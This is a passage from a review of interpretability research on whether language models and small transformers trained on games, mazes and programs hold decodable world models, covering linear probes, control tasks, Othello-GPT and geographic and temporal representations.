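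*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes a real experiment that resembles the walker on a line. Small transformers, networks with the same basic design as current language models, learned to predict the next step of random walks on a two-dimensional grid. Linear probes recovered the walker's position from the activations. The networks compute the position by averaging the moves so far with nearly equal weights, so at any given step a linear function of the input would also give the position. By Li and colleagues' standard, the representation is therefore not learned. It does seem to be emergent, because in one version of the task the activations distinguish three positions even though obstacles make the probabilities of the next step identical at all three.

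### How simple is simple?

These verdicts depend on which functions count as simple, and there is no agreed way to choose them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any function is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions some function will match any network to any algorithm, so that interventions on the network appear to have exactly the effects the algorithm predicts. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random parameters to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence, a task these untrained models cannot do. Allowing only linear functions removes the problem, but a linear function will miss whatever a network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point between these extremes.

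Even linear maps can be too permissive. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a world with two hidden variables and passed data from it through networks with random parameters. With about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly, although the networks had learned nothing. As a control, Li and colleagues suggest putting the data through a random function and checking whether a probe does just as well.

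Kutluozen and colleagues add a stricter test that reverses the ordinary probe by predicting the activations from the hidden variables. In networks with 1,024 units, this reverse prediction had an R² of about 0.2 with random parameters and 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights, while the ordinary probe was nearly perfect in both cases. They reserve the term "linear world model" for networks in which the variables account for most of the variation in the activations. The six image-processing networks they tested did better than random ones but fell well short of this standard. The standard would be harsh for a language model, because the activations at the word "apple" also have to encode grammar, topic and style. The apple's location might explain very little of their variation even if the model's answers depended on it.

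A researcher also has to choose M well. The ring network might encode the five cells as five evenly spaced points on a circle. A linear probe for a point's two coordinates would then succeed, but a linear probe for the cell's number would fail, because no weighted sum of the coordinates equals 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at successive points around the circle. The choice also matters for the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says that a network often represents a square more naturally as "mine" or "theirs" than as black or white.

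### Approximate fits and perfect tables

Real networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so Li and colleagues also accept a good approximation, without fixing how good it must be. If the moves on the ring are random, someone who always guessed the most common cell would be right for a quarter of the walks. A probe that was right for 60% would clearly have found something, but the network might still be using a rule of thumb for the rest. Li and colleagues accept this and treat an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour. Their example is the network trained on Othello, which represents the board internally but also relies on brittle heuristics.

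Approximation also makes it harder to show that a model is learned. In 89% of random ten-move walks, the total is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and each of these totals corresponds to a different cell. A linear classifier given only the raw moves can therefore identify the right cell 89% of the time. A probe on the activations would have to beat 89%, not 25%, to show that the network had contributed anything. Longer walks would make a better test because the walker goes around the ring more often. With a hundred moves, the same classifier is right less than half the time.

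Under Li and colleagues' definition, the tic-tac-toe lookup table does not have a model of the game, because a plain table has no intermediate representation of the board. It would count as having one under a definition based on behaviour alone.

But the table could be built as a network, with one unit for each sequence that is active only when that sequence is the input. A linear probe could then decode every board correctly by giving each unit the weights for the board its sequence produces, which would make the probe a second copy of the table. Testing the probe on sequences left out of its training would reveal the copying, since it would have no useful weights for their units.

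Another reason tic-tac-toe is a poor test is that pieces stay where the players put them, so the whole board is a linear function of the moves. A network that receives the moves in a suitable form therefore can't count as having learned the board. In Othello, a move can flip pieces already on the board, so the board is not a linear function of the moves.

### Beyond states

The definition leaves out how states change, so a network could satisfy it by representing the walker's current cell even if it couldn't work out where two more moves to the left would lead. In Andreas's terms, the definition describes a map rather than an orrery, which would also represent how states change.

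Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a model of states and transitions would fall short of human understanding. One of their examples comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, a person lines up 641 dominoes as the input, and chains of falling dominoes check for divisors. One particular domino would fall only if the machine found a divisor, and it never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes never fell either, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime. Similarly, a reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can also picture electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Niels Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms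 emit light only at certain frequencies.

An obvious reply is to include "641 is prime" among the states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if researchers can add any abstraction they like, no evidence could count against the claim that world models amount to understanding. A reviewer of their paper found the argument circular because it defines world models too narrowly to include such knowledge and then faults them for lacking it. Gupta and Pruthi replied that they had taken the level of abstraction from earlier research.

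Li and colleagues' definition partly answers the worry about evidence, because a researcher has to specify M and the simple functions before testing. A probe for primality could fail, or it could succeed for a trivial reason. If a network predicts which dominoes will fall, its output includes the chain that falls only for primes, so primality would not be emergent. A network that passed every test would encode and use the fact that 641 is prime, but it might still not understand why this explains the domino that never falls. Li and colleagues don't claim that passing the tests would show such understanding. They think that asking whether a network "understands" leads to confusion, and they use their definition to ask a different question that experiments can answer.

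## Decoding places, dates and other facts from a model's activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) made the best-known attempt to find a world model in a general-purpose language model. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, they decoded the coordinates of cities, lakes and buildings from the activations of Llama-2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released that year. Researchers have disagreed since then about what this result means.

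### A map from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists. Three contained the names of places, with 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The others contained 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with release dates, and 28,389 newspaper headlines. They ran each name or headline through the model, usually with no other text, and recorded the activations at its last token. Then they trained linear probes on part of each list to predict latitude and longitude, or the date, and tested the probes on the rest.

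For places around the world, R² was 0.88 in the smallest Llama-2 model (7 billion parameters) and 0.91 in the largest (70 billion). For years of death, it was 0.79 and 0.84. For places in New York, it was only 0.22 and 0.36, probably because few people write about most of the city's bridges and housing blocks. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. When the researchers plotted places at their decoded coordinates, the continents were recognisable.

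They concluded that language models learn more than superficial statistics and possess "basic ingredients of a world model". They conjectured that these ingredients belong to a larger causal model that Llama-2 uses for prediction, and a few small interventions on single neurons gave some evidence for this.

They also raised a serious objection to their own result. The activations might record only which country a place is in, with a separate pattern for each country. A probe could then give each pattern a weight equal to that country's average latitude, which would put every French town at the latitude of central France. The probe would score well even if the model had no map, because the probe would have learned the layout of the countries from its own training data.

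To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and then decoded the places in that country. For each town, they measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to the town's true location than it put the town itself. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a learned map, because patterns for larger regions that cut across borders could produce it too.

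### Memorised labels and unused information

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Because these categories are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's category.

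A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real categories and 71.2% accurate on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. The second probe could memorise nearly any assignment of words to categories, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

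*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for such baselines but objects to this one. In the control task, "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so it may be too unlike a real linguistic task for a fair comparison.

Control tasks are still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes the property. But they are little help in judging whether Llama-2 has a map of the world. If every place had random coordinates, a probe trained on some places would be useless for the rest, but the Llama-2 probes did well on places they had never seen. Memorised names can't explain that result, though associations between words still might.

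A probe's success on new names also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes of the networks trained on this version could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, about as well as in networks trained on mixed tenses. Most of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When they started with random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, where chance is 50%.

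*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found the same gap in language models, using probes that distinguish truthful from deceptive answers. Switching off features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's answer much more often than switching off features that only the probe relied on. Many of the features with large weights in the probe tracked whether the answer was truthful or deceptive without affecting the answer.

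### The same places without a language model

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz used static embeddings to reanalyze two of Gurnee and Tegmark's six lists, the places around the world and the historical figures. Barenholtz kept their training and test split and represented each name by the average of its words' embeddings.

Three widely used sets of static embeddings gave R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz then looked for words whose embeddings were most similar to those of places in one part of the world. Places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west were closer to the names of American universities. Places further south were closer to African and Australian terms and to the word "dengue". Together these words narrow down where a place is, even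 though none of them is a coordinate.

Averaging can't tell which of several places with the same name is meant, so Barenholtz also tried entity vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one for each Wikipedia article. Training fits each vector to predict the articles connected to its own article and the words around links to it. A city's vector therefore contains the associations of that city and not of its name, but it is still static. The table compares these vectors with two language models on the places and people that have an entity vector. The ordering columns give the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting the average of each country or century, so 1 would mean a perfect order and 0 no order.

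| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Median error (years) | Order within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 | 0.10 |
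| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 | 0.12 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model, on R² for coordinates, and come very close to Llama-2-7B on R² for year of death. But Pythia's typical error on coordinates is only half that of the entity vectors. R² gives heavy weight to the largest errors, so a representation can be more precise about most places and still have no higher R² if it puts a few on the wrong continent.

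R² is also a poor measure of whether there is a map. Using the average coordinates of each place's country as the prediction gives an R² of 0.96, higher than the largest Llama-2 model's score. Predicting the year someone died from the century alone gives an R² of almost exactly 1, because the list covers nearly 3,000 years. When Barenholtz replaced Llama-2's prediction for each place with its average prediction for the whole country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The differences Llama-2 predicted between places in the same country had been increasing the total error.

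Gurnee and Tegmark had feared this problem, and it accounts for most of Llama-2's lead over averaged embeddings. Richer word associations could supply the right country or century. A map should also order the towns within a country correctly, which none of the representations in the table does well.

Another of Barenholtz's analyses is more favourable to Llama-2, showing that it holds some information about positions within countries that averaged static embeddings lack. He removed from its activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country. R² for coordinates fell to about zero, as expected. But a new probe, trained on the remaining activations, ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above the values in the table. The original probe had probably captured little of this variation within countries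 because it was trained to reduce error over the whole globe. When he also removed everything that the static embeddings could account for, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

The hardest test left each of five continents out of the training data in turn. Predictions from every representation were then worse than guessing the average of the missing coordinates. With Europe left out, Llama-2's median error for European latitudes was 34 degrees, about the difference in latitude between Paris and Dakar. Under a random split, the median error for places around the world was 3 degrees.

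This failure doesn't prove that there is no map. A probe has to convert the model's own coordinates into latitude and longitude, and a conversion learned on four continents may not extend to a fifth. If a network stored each city as a point on a globe with three coordinates, longitude would not be a linear function of those coordinates, and a linear probe could predict it badly. But latitude would be close to linear, since it depends only on a point's height above the plane of the equator, so this doesn't readily explain why the probe of Llama-2 failed on latitude too.

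The probes did slightly better on dates. When they were trained on four of five periods and tested on the fifth, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors. Most of the error came from the earliest and latest periods, where the probes had to predict dates outside the range of their training data. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, even though the training data included nobody from that period.

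Barenholtz applied the same comparison to two claims about feelings. For the first, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activations of 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from control sentences. Averaged static embeddings ranked a pain sentence above a control sentence 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for the language models. The static embeddings were much worse at telling pain from intense pleasure. The second claim involved stories about twelve emotions, which a language model had written under instructions never to name the emotions. Static embeddings identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, where guessing would give 8%, because a story about grief can still mention funerals and tears without using the word "grief".

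Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even of new names, can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. He does not conclude that language models lack world models. He also notes that the entity vectors have two advantages over a language model. They start with the right article, whereas Llama-2 has to work out which place a name refers to, and they are trained on Wikipedia, the source of many of the test items. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, which was already far behind the best models when he published. A larger model might order towns better or cope with a missing continent.

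### Why the months form a circle

These comparisons show that word associations contain geographic information, but they don't explain why a linear probe can read it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) provides a mathematical explanation, which also covers why language models' activations for the months of the year lie roughly on a circle.

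The derivation starts from counts. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j near each other in a text, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the difference as

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

M is 0 for unrelated words and 0.4 for words that occur together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts. Training a static embedding such as Word2Vec closely approximates finding a vector for each word so that multiplying the matching entries of two words' vectors and adding the products gives M for that pair.

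The main assumption is that M depends only on how far apart two words are on a scale such as the calendar. M is then the same for January and March as for June and August, and December is as close to January as May is to June. Karkada and colleagues checked this on English Wikipedia and found that it holds well for months, with M falling roughly exponentially as the gap grows. C(d) denotes the value of M for a gap of d months.

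We can give each month t, numbered from 1 to 12, the value cos(2πt/12), a wave that completes one cycle a year. For April, for example, we then add up the values of all twelve months, weighting each by its C with April. May and March have the same weight, as do June and February. Because cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, the values for each such pair add up to a multiple of April's value. The whole sum is therefore April's value times a constant, λ₁, and the same constant applies to every other month. Sine waves behave the same way, as do waves with two, three or more cycles a year, each with its own constant λₙ.

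Waves with this property are the natural building blocks for vectors that have to reproduce M. After subtracting the average of the twelve vectors, and choosing suitable axes, the vector for month t is

wₜ = √(2/12) × [√λ₁ cos(2πt/12), √λ₁ sin(2πt/12), √λ₂ cos(4πt/12), √λ₂ sin(4πt/12), …]

where λₙ is the sum of C(d) cos(2πnd/12) over all gaps d from 0 to 11. For twelve months the list has five pairs of entries and a final one that alternates between plus and minus.

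The first two entries place the months in order around a circle, 30 degrees apart, and account for the most variation among the vectors. If C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every month of separation, λ₁ is about 1.98 and λ₂ about 0.98, so the first pair accounts for 44% of the variation and the second for 22%. A plot of the two main dimensions therefore shows a circle. The second pair goes around twice in twelve months and bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers had already seen in three-dimensional plots.

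Years don't wrap around, so the waves for them don't fit a whole number of cycles, but the slowest waves are still the strongest. A linear probe can combine waves of different speeds into a nearly straight line, whose height gives the date. The same method works for maps, with waves that vary across two dimensions. The US states are not evenly spaced, so their waves have no simple formula. Karkada and colleagues instead computed the waves numerically, from invented statistics in which the value for two states depends only on the distance between them. The results resembled the main patterns in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

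Slow waves give a rough position, and each faster wave sharpens it. For evenly spaced points, halving the paper's bound on a probe's squared error takes twice as many dimensions for dates and about four times as many for places. The faster waves needed for fine detail are also the weakest, which fits Barenholtz's finding that probes are much better at picking the right country than at placing a town inside it.

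Real text breaks the symmetry in places. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. "May" sits off the circle in static embeddings because it is also a verb. Gemma shows the same distortion when given only the month's name, but after the words "The month of the year is", "May" moves closer to its proper position layer by layer. The proofs cover only static embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues say that explaining such effects of context would need a further theory.

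Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B represents August as a point on a circle of months when it reads the word, but doesn't find the month six months later by rotating half a turn. Instead, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant activations from the month question into an unrelated addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

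### Two readings of the same statistics

If counting words is enough to produce a circle of months and a rough map, a successful probe is not evidence that a language model has a world model. But the counts have this structure because winter follows autumn and Lyon is closer to Geneva than to Lima, so learning from them might be how a system that has only text acquires a model of the world.

An experiment by Karkada and colleagues bears on the second view. They altered the Wikipedia counts so that no month occurred with any other month more or less often than chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because the order could be recovered from how the months occurred with other words, such as "ski" with December and "beach" with August. A vocabulary of just the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but number words from "one" to "seventeen"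 did not help.

They explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Suppose each word i has a peak season tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at the peak and averages zero over the year. If the season is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. The symmetry that the derivation had to assume now follows from the fact that many words vary with the seasons. Because thousands of words carry the same signal, deleting a few counts does little damage.

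So the season shapes the text, and the embedding recovers an arrangement that matches the season. This somewhat supports the idea that text alone can produce an internal copy of relations in the world, and Karkada and colleagues even call it "a form of perceptual grounding". But the argument applies equally to Word2Vec. Anyone who counts a decodable map as a world model has to accept that a fixed table of word vectors contains one, and that the finding is therefore not specific to language models.

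The hidden variable may also differ from the one a researcher has in mind. British spelling goes with eastern longitudes largely because of where Britain had colonies. An embedding that captures this pattern contains real information about the world, but that information is as much historical as geographic, and a probe trained on longitude can't separate the two. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It draws a line from early texts to late ones in the output of commercial embedding models and ranks other texts along it. The paper presents the resulting order of presidential speeches and news as further evidence of representations that reflect the real world. Its control, which draws the line between randomly chosen texts, guards against noise but doesn't rule out that the original line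 tracks changes in vocabulary.

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against co-occurrence as the explanation. It compares models tuned to receive locations as written coordinates with models tuned to receive them as continuous numerical signals. If only co-occurrence mattered, the written coordinates should be the easiest to decode, but the continuous signals did as well or better. This is good evidence that a language model can learn an organised representation of space when given locations as input, but weaker evidence about models that have only read about places.

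The condition that a world model be learned, meaning that no simple function of the input already gives the answer, helps to separate whether those models add information to their input from whether they add anything more than a richer set of associations. Averaging Llama-2's input embeddings over a name gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude, and its later layers reach 0.88. The network therefore adds a good deal, mostly by working out which place the name refers to and what country it is in. The results from entity vectors suggest that much of this need not be more than associations. Positions within countries are the hardest part to explain with entity vectors, but Barenholtz measured how much of that information survives only against static embeddings, and the correlations are modest.

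Tests in which word associations and location disagree would be more decisive. Barenholtz recommends such tests, using items whose described location differs from what their names would lead one to expect. A stricter version would use two texts with the same words in a different order, such as "Arlen is north of Madrid and Corvo is south of it" and "Corvo is north of Madrid and Arlen is south of it". Both villages are invented, so there are no associations to draw on, and the two texts have identical averaged word embeddings. If a probe trained on real cities placed Arlen further north after the first text than after the second, static associations could not explain the difference.

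## Small models trained on games, mazes and programs

A probe that recovers a town's longitude may be relying on associations such as British spellings, and nobody can list every such association in ordinary text. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a small world, generating text from it, and training a network only on that text. For example, the network may receive the list of moves in a board game, but it never receives the board. The researchers know everything in the training data and the exact state of the world after every token. They can also compare the trained network with an untrained copy.

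### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Two black and two white discs start in the centre. Black moves first, and the players take turns placing a disc on an empty square so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the last few moves are not enough to work out the current position.

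In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares is a token, represented by numbers that start out random, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. They trained one copy on about 140,000 games between human players and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

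On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on human games. Before training, the figure was 93.29%. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

They then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for 47% of squares. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong for only 1.7% at the best layer of the network trained on random games, compared with about 26% on an untrained one. An untrained network still preserves some information about the moves,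 so probes that could work out the board by themselves should have done better on it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models (2025)* compares the result to finding that someone calling out legal moves has also arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board. The natural conclusion is that the caller uses the seeds, which one could test by moving a seed and listening for a different call.

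Li and colleagues did the equivalent by editing the model's activations. To change a white disc on E6 to black, for example, they adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because those layers also use the activations of earlier moves, which still encode the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc's encoded colour back to the original.

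Changing a disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. For an edited board with eight legal moves, for example, Li and colleagues took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game contains such a board, so the network cannot have memorised which moves follow it.

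### Mine and yours

Because the linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. When they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent), linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

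A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for one of my discs and −1 for one of yours, and let s be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × s.

If the activations contain m, a linear probe for c needs a positive weight on m when Black is about to move and a negative weight when White is. The probe uses the same weight in both cases, so it can't recover the colour. It can still identify empty squares, and it would be right about half the time on the others. With 53% of squares empty, its accuracy would be 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured for linear probes with the old labels.

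The new labels also made interventions simpler. Adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer was enough to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

The categories "mine" and "yours" suit the task because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can use the same computations on every turn. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A probe may fail only because the network uses different categories from the researcher. Othello had few alternative categories to try, but a researcher looking for a concept such as debt or friendship in a model trained on ordinary text has no short list of alternatives.

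Sometimes there may be no right label. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity, in which one neuron holds the squared distance between two objects. Researchers could call this either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

### More networks and harder games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven families of language model on Othello, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Versions already trained on ordinary text had no advantage, and they usually did worse than the others when trained on fewer games.

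Yuan and Søgaard then fitted linear mappings from one network's activations to another's. Similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. This is hard to accept because the mapping compares networks with each other, not with the board. These networks had also trained on only 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their moves in random games were illegal, so what they shared was not an accurate use of the board.

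Random games are also unusual as training data, because nobody is trying to win. Probes recovered the board less accurately from the Othello network trained on human games, and even the best were wrong for 9.4% of squares. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this network had seen too few games. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games, written as ordinary game records and read one character at a time.

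The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe identified each square as empty or as one of the twelve kinds of piece with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen also subtracted the pattern for a piece that the network was about to move. If the network then continued as if the piece were gone, its moves should be legal on a board without that piece. After the edit, 92% of them were, compared with 40.5% before it. The edit also made other pawns less distinct in the decoded board.

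A network can score well on ordinary games and still fail often against an opponent designed to cause mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess networks against such an opponent. It makes only legal moves, but always chooses the one after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves against it. One network, trained on ten million random games, had a legal move rate of at least 99.75% on ordinary test games, but made illegal moves in 97% of its games against this opponent. Another, trained on 16 million human games, failed in just under 40% of the games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of those that began with 60 random moves.

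Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that most of these networks use the board that a probe can decode. In one test, the opponent chose moves to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. When networks trained on the larger datasets then made an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the decoded board at least 80% of the time.

This conflicts with Karvonen's interventions less than it seems to, because Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where the network has nearly finished computing its move. Karvonen's probes decoded the board most accurately at layer 12 of 16 in one network and layer 6 of 8 in the other. A board that a probe can still read in the last layer may be left over from earlier computations that used it. But Balogh and Jelasity's contests show that an accurately decoded board does not guarantee legal moves.

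### Mazes

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues trained networks to write out the path through a maze, given a list of the open connections between neighbouring cells, followed by a start and a goal. The layout is in the input, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the networks inferred it. The experiment is more informative about how they store and use it.

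In the first layer, attention gathers information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows them. To find the patterns involved, Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. It learns these patterns without labels, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the categories in advance.

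One maze network had a separate internal pattern for each connection. When the researchers switched on the pattern for a connection missing from the maze, the network could route its path through the wall. Switching off a pattern to close an opening worked less well. A second network failed whenever the text listed more connections than it was trained on, but it could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers switched on internally. Its failures therefore came at least partly from trouble reading longer lists, rather than trouble using a maze with more openings.

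### Programs and the probe's own work

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a network on programs that steer a robot around a grid with obstacles. The programs use five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Each training text shows five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final one. The text never shows the grids in between. After training on 500,000 such texts, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

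Jin and Rinard then probed the network as it wrote each command, to see whether its activations encoded the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle lay ahead. The probes had some success, but they might have worked out the robot's state themselves instead of reading it from the activations. If the activations held only a list of the commands so far, a probe could still learn what each command does and trace the robot's path.

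To test this, the researchers kept the activations but changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, all five commands change meaning. For example, "turn right" moves the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations contained only a list of commands, probes should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. The table gives each probe's average percentage accuracy over the three properties.

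| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Left and right swapped | 57.3 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| All five changed | 53.1 | 66.7 | 76.1 |

Every probe recovered the original meanings more easily than the changed ones, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the network represents some of what the programs do. The size of the effect is harder to judge. Changing all five commands results in four turning commands instead of two, so the robot's direction is probably harder to follow whatever the network represents. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but the new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one, so a probe could recover it from a network that represents only the original path. The second row may therefore understate the network's contribution, and the third row may overstate it.

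In the control, a probe with two hidden layers reached 76.1% on meanings that the network had never encountered. The probe can therefore do much of the task by itself, so most of its 82.3% on the original meanings is not evidence about the network.

### A board built from narrow rules

Othello-GPT can't follow a game as a person would, by applying each move to the board left by the one before. It has only eight layers, and a board computed in the late layers for one move can't be fed into the early layers for the next. Nanda and colleagues note that going through a full game step by step would take as many layers as moves, up to 60.

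OthelloGPT relies heavily on narrow rules that apply to particular squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that responds when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" (the opponent's). It responds regardless of whose discs were on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

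Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by predicting each neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The predictions were accurate, with an R² above 0.7, for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers. Many neurons at this stage respond to board patterns that make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal that might make H3 legal.

For each square, the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of cases where that pattern was present, and in 9% of cases where a different pattern made the move legal. These neurons therefore affect the output, but the network must also have other ways to find the same moves.

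Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. From about the thirtieth move, the network often identifies all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board is correct. Fewer squares are empty by then, and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing this representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, averaging 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit.

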